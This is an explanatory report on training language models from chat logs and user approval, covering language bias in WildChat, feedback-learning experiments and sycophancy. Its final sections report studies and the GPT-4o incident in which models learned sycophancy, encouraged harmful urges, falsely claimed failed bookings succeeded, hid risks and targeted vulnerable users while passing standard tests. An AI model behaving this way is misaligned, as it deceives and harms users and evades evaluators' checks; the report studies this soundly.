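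English's share of WildChat depends on whether one counts conversations or turns. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English conversations, or 46% of the total, compared with 53% of turns. These figures imply that English conversations averaged about 2.9 turns and the others about 2.2. People writing in other languages may have got what they needed sooner or given up after poor replies. Either way, English would get extra weight in training that uses follow-up messages as implicit feedback. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, English accounts for 78% of both conversations and turns, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds 777,453 conversations labelled as English.

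Counts of languages are even less reliable. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues report 65 in the same dataset. The two teams used different software to identify languages, and, at least for WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 prompts. A language can be on the longer list because of a few messages, some of which the software may have mislabelled.

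The users also differ from the general public. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. Most of the English questions they sampled were about coding and software, and some groups of near-identical prompts may have come from automated scripts. Zhao and colleagues believe that most WildChat users work in or around IT, and note that people shared the link on several Reddit forums. Anonymity may also have attracted people who didn't want their conversations traced to them. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.46% of user turns as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's filter flagged was sexual.

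Collecting more conversations in the same way doesn't solve the problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds huge spikes in the daily number of conversations and IP addresses in the later part of WildChat-4.8M, a newer and larger release. This activity did not look like real conversation, so the study avoids most of it by using only data from before September 2024.

Privacy protection was also uneven across languages. Zhao and colleagues name ten languages in which they removed personal details such as names and phone numbers. Hindi, Arabic and Burmese are not among them, so a cautious company with similar tools might discard chats in those languages.

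These logs might still show what people want from a chatbot, if speakers of different languages want similar things. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, tested this by using a language model to sort prompts from WildChat and Chatbot Arena by type, with 10,000 prompts in each of six languages. Writing tasks were the most common type in every language, at 30% to 45%, while mathematics made up 3% to 7%. Programming ranged from 6% in German to 17% in Russian.

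Wu and colleagues conclude that users share interests, but warn that the two sites may not represent the general population. Their categories are also too broad to capture local concerns; for example, a letter to a landlord in Lucknow and a cover letter for a job in Berlin both count as writing. The six languages studied (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian) all have plenty of text online, so the similarity may not extend to Uzbek or Hindi.

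### Multilingual students in Curaçao and Aruba

Even a complete log would contain only what people chose to type. On the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba, for example, most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole in daily life. The creole is called Papiamentu on Curaçao and Papiamento on Aruba, and its spelling differs between the islands. It has at most about 350,000 speakers, too few to reach the million users that OpenAI required for its ranking.

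In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) asked 42 students at the islands' universities to hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and the other about local food and culture. The chatbot opened both in English, but the researchers told students they could answer in any language and switch whenever they liked. The chatbot had instructions to reply in the language of the student's latest message. Depending on the session, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

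English dominated both conversations, but Papiamentu/o and Spanish together rose from 14.9% of messages about university to 23.6% of those about food and culture. With so few students, this overall rise could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). The rise was statistically significant among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5 (from 2.8% to 22.4%), but the share hardly changed among the 24 who used Llama (from 23.9% to 24.5%). The researchers did not assign the models at random, so differences between the students, rather than the models, may explain this gap.

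The conversation about food always came second, so some students may have switched languages because they had become comfortable with the chatbot, or had noticed that it switched when they did, rather than because of the topic. A comparison group of 20 international students in Curaçao showed a similar pattern, with English falling from 99.0% to 87.1% of messages as some moved to Urdu, Punjabi, Spanish and other languages. But they held the conversations in the same order, so this result has the same weakness.

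English was the students' most common choice only with AI, where 67% preferred it. About 74% named Papiamentu/o as their main language with family and 83% with friends, while 60% named Dutch for university. Bush and colleagues suggest that students may expect the chatbot to work best in English. Students who rated themselves as more familiar with AI also switched languages less often, though this is only a correlation among 35 students. If experience teaches people to write in English, each person could write fewer messages in Papiamentu/o as chatbots become more popular.

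When a chatbot fails to reply in a user's language, the user may switch to English, and the log can then misrepresent which language they wanted to use. In one exchange, a student wrote in Papiamentu/o about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, and the chatbot replied in Spanish. The student then switched to English to order the chatbot to speak Papiamentu. Software would label that message as English, even though the student was asking for Papiamentu.

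When students switched languages, they usually did so between messages. They mixed languages within a message only 13 times, or in about 2% to 3% of messages in each part of the study. Labelling the language of each message would record most of this switching, but a single label for the whole conversation or user would not. Asha's mixture of Hindi and English within a sentence would be harder to label with either method.

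### How much a log leaves out

For the students in Curaçao and Aruba, a chat log would understate use of the local language at least threefold. Roughly three-quarters spoke mainly Papiamentu/o with their families, but Papiamentu/o and Spanish together made up less than a quarter of the messages about food and culture. The comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts messages. The English opening probably widened the gap, and university students may use more English than other islanders. Applying the same factor to Hindi or Burmese would be a mistake, but the gap does show that people can make little use of their main family language in chats.

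A chat log may represent a community's concerns better than its language. Two-thirds of the messages in the conversation about food and culture were in Dutch or English, so a developer who kept only those in Papiamentu/o would discard most of what the students wrote about their own islands. Selecting chats by country as well as by language would keep more of these messages, and would also include an Indian tenant's question in English about a deposit.

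But the students discussed local food because the researchers chose the topic. Ordinary logs contain only the questions people think are worth asking a chatbot, and people who get poor answers in their own language may switch to English or stop using the chatbot. In India, women and people over 35 would probably ask a disproportionate share of the missing questions. More chats from the same users would not supply them. To find out what is missing, researchers would need to ask people who rarely or never use a chatbot, in the languages they speak at home.

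## Experiments that train models on chat logs

AI companies rarely publish what happens to their models when they train on users' chats, so most of the public evidence comes from experiments on much smaller models. Nearly all of these experiments use WildChat. Researchers take an existing model, train it on data they extract from its chat logs, and compare it with the original.

Several of these experiments report scores on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions. A judge model compares the tested model's answers with a reference model's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The AlpacaEval scores below come from a version that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

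### Rewriting and ranking replies

Jin and colleagues at Meta call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. It has five steps:

1. Filter the log. They dropped all prompts that were not in English, users with fewer than three conversations or more than 100, and conversations of more than ten turns. A language model then picked out the users who gave meaningful feedback.
2. Summarise each user's preferences in up to five points.
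3. Make preference pairs, either by rewriting replies that users complained about or by having an existing reward model rank 64 candidates.
4. Discard poor pairs, judged mainly by that reward model's scores.
5. Train Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs, with the summary of the user's preferences added to each prompt.

The researchers held back conversations from 100 users for testing. They used OpenAI's o3 model to compare the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones and predict which the user would have preferred. They also trained control models without the users' feedback on the replies.

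| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original replies | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New replies, ignoring the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites that use the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Ranking, ignoring the user's preferences | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Ranking that uses the user's preferences | 51.3% | 77.9% |

The controls achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement on the held-out conversations and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval. Users' opinions therefore helped most when the test measured how well the model pleased those users. The controls started from the same users' prompts, so the experiment does not show whether real prompts work better than invented ones.

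Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Like o3, they judged on behalf of strangers.

The rewriting method worked well only with quality checks, which raised its gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the held-out conversations and from 3.3 to 17.7 on standard benchmarks. With these checks, a complaint counted only if an existing reward model approved the resulting rewrite. Variety among users also helped, as training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount from ten.

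Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated. The simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in a maths solution, which human annotators had already marked. Real users would sometimes misidentify that step.

### Turning reactions into a reward model

Jin and colleagues took prompts from the log and used an existing reward model. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead built a reward model from users' reactions, then used it to train a language model on prompts from another source.

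The researchers kept only the English and Chinese conversations in a newer release of WildChat. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to sort each follow-up message into one of five categories: rejection, correction, unclear, positive engagement or satisfaction. They discarded most of the unclear messages but relabelled 12,310 as positive because the user had reacted well to something similar within two turns. This left about 186,000 replies, each with a label from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

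The reward model learns to estimate three probabilities for each reply: that the user's reaction will be above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6, which is the predicted average reaction. Unlike the Bradley–Terry method, this method can score a reply without comparing it to another.

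The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, did better than eight existing reward models on some tests and worse on others. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may have the more attractive style, it picked the better reply 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the others. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well below the top score of 95.1%.

Peng and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-8B write eight replies to each of about 20,000 prompts and trained it to prefer the reply their reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when the replies were scored by ArmoRM, a reward model built from conventional preference pairs. This is better evidence than Meta's that users' reactions contain useful information, because the log affected training only through the reward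 model.

However, some labels may reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the reply rather than the user's reaction. When a user's message is unclear, the instructions allow the model to mark a good reply as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. This may help explain why roughly 55,000 of the 186,000 labels are positive, although only 1% of follow-ups in an initial sample were positive and 17% were negative.

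Users also complained when the model rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the total. In tests where refusing was right, their smaller reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the correction, compared with 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, however, the share of tests in which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. If a few hundred labels can matter this much, a small language group could in principle affect a reward model's behaviour, but so could a small number of mistakes in interpreting that group's messages.

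### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use neither a reward model nor a classifier during training. Their method, self-distillation, relies on the model's own ability to understand a complaint:

1. Take a conversation, the logged reply and the user's next message.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each word of the reply, given the conversation so far.
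3. Show the model the user's next message as well, and calculate the probabilities again.
4. Train the model, without the next message, to make words more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The size of the adjustment for each word is

A = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose a formal Hindi word in the chatbot's first reply to Asha has a probability of 10%, which falls to 2% once the model has seen her request for simpler language. A is then −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. An everyday word that rises from 10% to 30% has an A of 1.1, so training makes it more likely. If Asha had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would have stayed almost the same, and the model would have learned little.

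Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback* (2024), in which Shi, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to find WildChat conversations where users showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and gained between 0.8 and 2.5 points on four other measures. Training on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised its AlpacaEval score only to 50.7% and slightly lowered its score on hard maths and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

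As a check, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the replies came from GPT-3.5, a weaker model than Qwen3-4B, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Self-distillation avoids copying these replies, but when used on old logs, it can only make the words in them more or less likely. In the case of the student in Curaçao who wanted Papiamentu and got Spanish, the method could make the Spanish words less likely, but the reply contains no Papiamentu to reinforce. A model that already writes good Papiamentu might switch to it, while one that doesn't would need examples from elsewhere.

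In a separate experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the reactions of one simulated user, who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's tastes flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. A little feedback can change a model's style quickly when everyone giving it agrees. The experiment did not include users who wanted opposite things at the same time, as people in a shared log often do.

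### How much feedback the logs contain

Estimates of how often WildChat's users give feedback vary widely. The highest comes from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), who labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-up messages in 34 conversations, read by people | 92% |
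| Jin and colleagues | Follow-up messages, sorted by GPT-4o | 38% |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-up messages, sorted by gpt-oss-120b | 18% |
| Shi and colleagues | Multi-turn conversations, sorted by GPT-4o | 13% |

Much of the gap comes from how the studies defined feedback. Liu and colleagues counted any turn in which a user rephrased a request or asked for something missing from the reply. Peng and colleagues required an explicit sign of approval or disapproval, and treated the remaining 82% as neutral. Asha's request for a simpler answer clearly counts under the first definition but might not under the second. A strict definition excludes many mild requests like hers, while a loose one can count the next step of a task as a complaint.

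Automatic classifiers also add errors. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations that they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed better with human annotators, scoring 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

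Praise is rare, and it does not always mean that a reply was good. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, or to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would therefore reward some answers the model should not have given.

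### Whether complaints make good training data

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to sets of 20,000 prompts, then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those replies. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the scores for training with WildChat prompts.

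| Replies used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Replies to the same prompts that address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

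Of the three kinds of training, the one that addressed the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

This seems to contradict Meta's results, but the two studies used different training methods. Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate the new replies, without using a reward model to remove bad ones. Jin and colleagues trained on pairs that included a reply to avoid, and they filtered heavily. Without the filter, their gains nearly disappeared too. In both studies, taking the complaint into account added little on general tests. In Meta's experiment, it raised the AlpacaEval score by only half a point.

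A complaint may still be good evidence of what the person who made it wants, but it can be poor evidence of what other users want. If Asha asks for mixed Hindi and English, a model that learns to write that way for everyone will annoy a stranger who has asked in formal Hindi.

### Learning every night from polite users

These experiments mostly train a model once on a fixed set of chats. In a service that kept learning from its users, mistakes could build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with very small Qwen3 models, mainly one with 0.6 billion parameters. Each day followed the same routine:

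1. The model tries 30 tasks, such as buying men's loafers in a given size from a simulated online shop.
2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt.
3. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to learn from.
4. Overnight, the model trains on those attempts and on recent earlier ones.

Kongsilp varied the judge and regularly tested the model on 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. A version that also received the user's comments scored 5 at the end of a year, lower than at the start.

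The alternative was a separate small model that read only the user's request and reaction. Kongsilp trained the first version mostly on Peng and colleagues' reaction labels. It classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second version, trained on more varied examples, still counted such polite thanks as success. In three of its five runs, the shopping model learned from such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and stayed there.

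The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the score with the best possible judge, but by day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22. Nearly all their lessons were correct, but there were only about two a day. Kongsilp does not know why the scores fell.

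Even if the reader interprets every reaction correctly, it can learn only what the user knows. In a second set of experiments, the model handled customer service for an airline and a shop, and customers could not see whether it had changed their booking or order. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer thanked the model in a mix of French and English after it had failed to cancel their flights, and the reader was 99% confident that this meant success. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Asha's thumbs-up has the same problem, because she cannot easily check the law on her deposit.

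These results should not be applied directly to ChatGPT. The models were tiny, and in the shop they mostly learned to finish a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. Kongsilp also designed the polite shoppers, so the experiments do not measure how often real people thank a chatbot that has failed them. But they show that a few wrongly accepted failures can do lasting damage when there are few examples to learn from. This could be a problem for any system that trains separately on conversations in a language with few users.

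### Which languages the studies included

None of the five training studies in the table below reports gains by language.

| Study | Languages in the training data | Language of the tests | Who or what judged the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | English only | Mainly English | o3, GPT-4 Turbo and ten people; answer keys for reasoning |
| Peng and colleagues | English and Chinese | Mainly English | Answer keys and GPT-4o-mini |
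| Kleine Buening and colleagues | No language filter stated | Mainly English | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and automatic checks |
| Liu and colleagues | No language filter stated | Mainly English | GPT-4 |
| Kongsilp | Simulated users; no comparison of languages | Mainly English | The tasks' own scoring |

The first two studies used no chats in Hindi, Burmese or Uzbek, unless software had mislabelled their language. The studies by Kleine Buening and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues may have used such chats, since almost half of WildChat's turns are in languages other than English. But tests in English can't show whether training on them made a model better or worse at Hindi.

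Both Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues report that more users make better training data, which is encouraging for new markets. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and got better reward models when the data came from ten times as many people. But their users all wrote in English or Chinese, and adding a thousand people who write in Burmese may not have the same effect as adding a thousand who want the same kind of English answer.

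Some of the studies also treat unusual preferences as noise. Shi and colleagues wanted their test set to represent the majority's view, so they grouped similar requests and chose the examples whose preferences were closest to the rest of the group. Peng and colleagues tested whether their reward model could predict satisfaction, and removed complaints from the test that they thought reflected personal preference instead of a poor reply. This makes sense for measuring general quality. But if only a few people in a log want replies in mixed Hindi and English, such a test may leave out their preference and so fail to show whether the model serves them.

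### How the methods could treat languages unequally

Jin et al. and Peng et al. openly excluded most languages. Other steps could disadvantage under-represented languages less visibly. The studies measured several underlying problems, but not how they differ between languages, so the rest of the argument is conjecture.

Language filters rely on labels. If software labels Asha's chat as Hindi, an English-only filter removes all of it, including her English words. If the software labels it as English, the filter keeps it, but later steps may handle it badly. Length rules could also wrongly remove messages. Peng and colleagues removed user messages of fewer than five words. Burmese is not always written with spaces between words, so a program that used spaces to count words could mistake a full sentence for a very short message.

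Feedback classifiers may also make more mistakes in languages less common in their training data. The instructions and examples of praise and complaint that Peng and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b are all in English. Kongsilp measured a similar problem with unfamiliar tasks. The second version of the reaction reader was meant to mistake at most 3% of complaints for approval, but when Kongsilp retrained it without examples of booking and ordering, it misread 8.1% of the complaints about those tasks. An unfamiliar language could have a similar or larger effect.

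Even a bigger model has trouble recognising indirect complaints. Kongsilp had Qwen3-32B write several kinds of reactions and then classify them, and it classified about half of its politely unhappy and sarcastic messages as approval. In Hindi, "theek hai" can mean that something is fine or that the speaker has given up arguing. If speakers of a language complain indirectly more often, a log could record more of the model's failures in that language as successes. The studies do not measure whether this happens.

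Training a model to imitate old replies is also risky. Imitating GPT-3.5's replies halved Qwen3-4B's score on a test in English, which was probably GPT-3.5's strongest language. Its Burmese replies were probably worse, so imitating them could do more harm. Methods that learn from complaints could benefit from bad replies, which give users more to correct, but only if the model understands the corrections and can write something better.

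A method that learns from successes will learn most where the model already succeeds. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiments, the shop had more than twice as many practice tasks as the airline. Yet even when the judge knew the true outcome, about three-quarters of the lessons came from the airline, where the models succeeded more often. After training, the larger model did better on airline tasks (35%, up from 28%) but worse on phone support, which it had never practised (10%, down from 32%). There were only three runs, and the experiment compared tasks, not languages. But if a chatbot succeeds more often in English than in Hindi, English could similarly make up a larger share of the lessons than of the conversations.

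Training on chat logs can improve a model, at least a small one tested mainly in English, and filtering out noise increases the gains. The experiments do not show that the model improves for people whose language is rare in the log. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on equally large logs, one with many Hindi chats and one with few, and ask Hindi speakers to compare the replies. WildChat comes with language labels, so they could run a first version of this test on its more common languages, such as Russian, without collecting new chats.

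## What happens when user approval is the training signal

In most of the experiments above, training on users' reactions improved small models. But people also approve of flattery and false agreement, so training on their approval can make a model more sycophantic. This appears to be part of why ChatGPT became more sycophantic in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

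The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

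Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which try the model on a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users liked it. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because they measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win.

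OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let problems with a model's personality or reliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions, and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and fuller release notes, but it did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without them. They could have been the main cause, or a minor one that mattered only because other changes had weakened the primary reward. OpenAI also gave no results by language or country, so sycophancy may have risen everywhere or mainly in English, and ratings from India may have contributed a lot or hardly at all.

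### How a slight bias grows in training

A small preference for agreement among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that don't. The bias then passes through three steps:

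1. Raters choose agreeing replies over correcting ones slightly more often than not.
2. The reward model turns this preference into a gap between the two kinds of reply. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rule puts the agreeing reply 0.20 points higher.
3. RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales, so agreement becomes more common.

The size of the change is

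change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(reward/β)) / Z

A is 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the replies that agree also tend to have high rewards. Z is the average of exp(reward/β). One calculates both over the replies that the starting model would write, because training of this kind can only change how often those replies appear. Since Z is always positive, the covariance alone determines whether agreement rises or falls. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the quantity in this formula.)

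Suppose the starting model agrees with Asha's claim about double the deposit 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time, so the agreeing reply has a reward of 0.20 and the correcting one a reward of 0. With β = 1, exp(reward/β) is 1.22 for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.22, or 0.047, and Z is 1.07. Agreement therefore rises by about 4 points, to 34%. Stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller β, has a much larger effect:

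| Agreement in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 34% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |

The second row shows why the starting model matters. A model that already answers correctly seldom agrees with a false claim, so training has little agreement to amplify. This could put under-represented languages at a disadvantage even if their speakers like flattery no more than anyone else. Before training, a model might agree with 1% of false claims about Californian tenancy law but 30% of those about Indian law, because its answers on Indian law are less reliable. With β = 0.1, the same slight bias among raters would raise those rates to 7% and 76%. Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

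Strong preferences affect the average reward more than weak ones, so the average can favour correction even when a slight majority of raters prefer agreement in most pairs. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average reward favours correction by 0.28. A few corrections that almost everyone recognises as better can therefore keep training from pushing a model towards agreement, at least when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can push the model towards agreement.

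The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log(average exp(reward/β) of agreeing replies / average exp(reward/β) of correcting replies)

If the result is negative, there is no penalty. In Asha's case λ is 0.20, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. They prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the result of ordinary RLHF among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one. It therefore changes the rest of the training as little as possible, but doesn't bring agreement below its starting level.

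To apply the penalty, a developer must know which beliefs are false and have software that can recognise agreement with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes. They have not tested this exact penalty, but cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

### How common the bias is

Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in public reward models. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the average reward was higher for agreement. When they generated several replies per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the others. Training against these reward models would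 therefore make a model more truthful on most of the questions but less truthful on a large minority.

People show a modest preference for replies that validate the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far replies in three preference datasets did this. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was more validating than the alternative 28.4% of the time and less validating 19.8% of the time. The gap was similar in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic, but almost vanished in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries (15.8% against 14.3%). In the remaining comparisons, the two replies tied on validation. Much of the preference for validation came from cases in which the user was right.

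The datasets differed most when users made false claims about morality or relationships. Arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, as do people who rate replies with a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judging replies to one's own questions makes the bias worse, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that agrees with it. The Arena result is consistent with this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on any of these choices.

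Paid raters could also be biased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, a bias that averaging would not remove, but they present no data.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of behaviour well beyond flattery, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B hold four kinds of conversation with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both, then repeated the process with new conversations.

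| Conversation | What led to high ratings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talks | Support for a harmful urge, such as using drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip or table | Not mentioning that the booking had failed, which the user could not see | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
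| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

Llama had been through safety training and behaved well at first in most of these settings, but it learned the harmful behaviours within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward it. A profile at the start of each conversation described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model still targeted these users when the profiles didn't call anyone gullible, so it had found other clues.

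Safeguards worked only partly. Adding conventional safety data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when it formed up to 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about success to the subtler tactic of discouraging people from booking. Standard tests would not have revealed the targeting, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

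Williams and colleagues built these settings to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. For example, the booking tool always failed, and the simulated users often enjoyed the risks they took. Real users would sometimes give negative feedback to the same replies.

### What happened with real users

A later experiment at Meta used feedback from real people. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and added a reward for predicted hearts in two of them. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

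| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness at the highest weight as 16%, but that percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reply that scores 0.25 higher than another should win 56% of comparisons, so the loss was real but modest.

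Goodbyes increased because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions also became more cheerful in tone. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

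This experiment is strong evidence that approval can change a deployed model, because Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because they did not measure whether the model agreed with more false beliefs or treated vulnerable people differently. They also gave no results by language.

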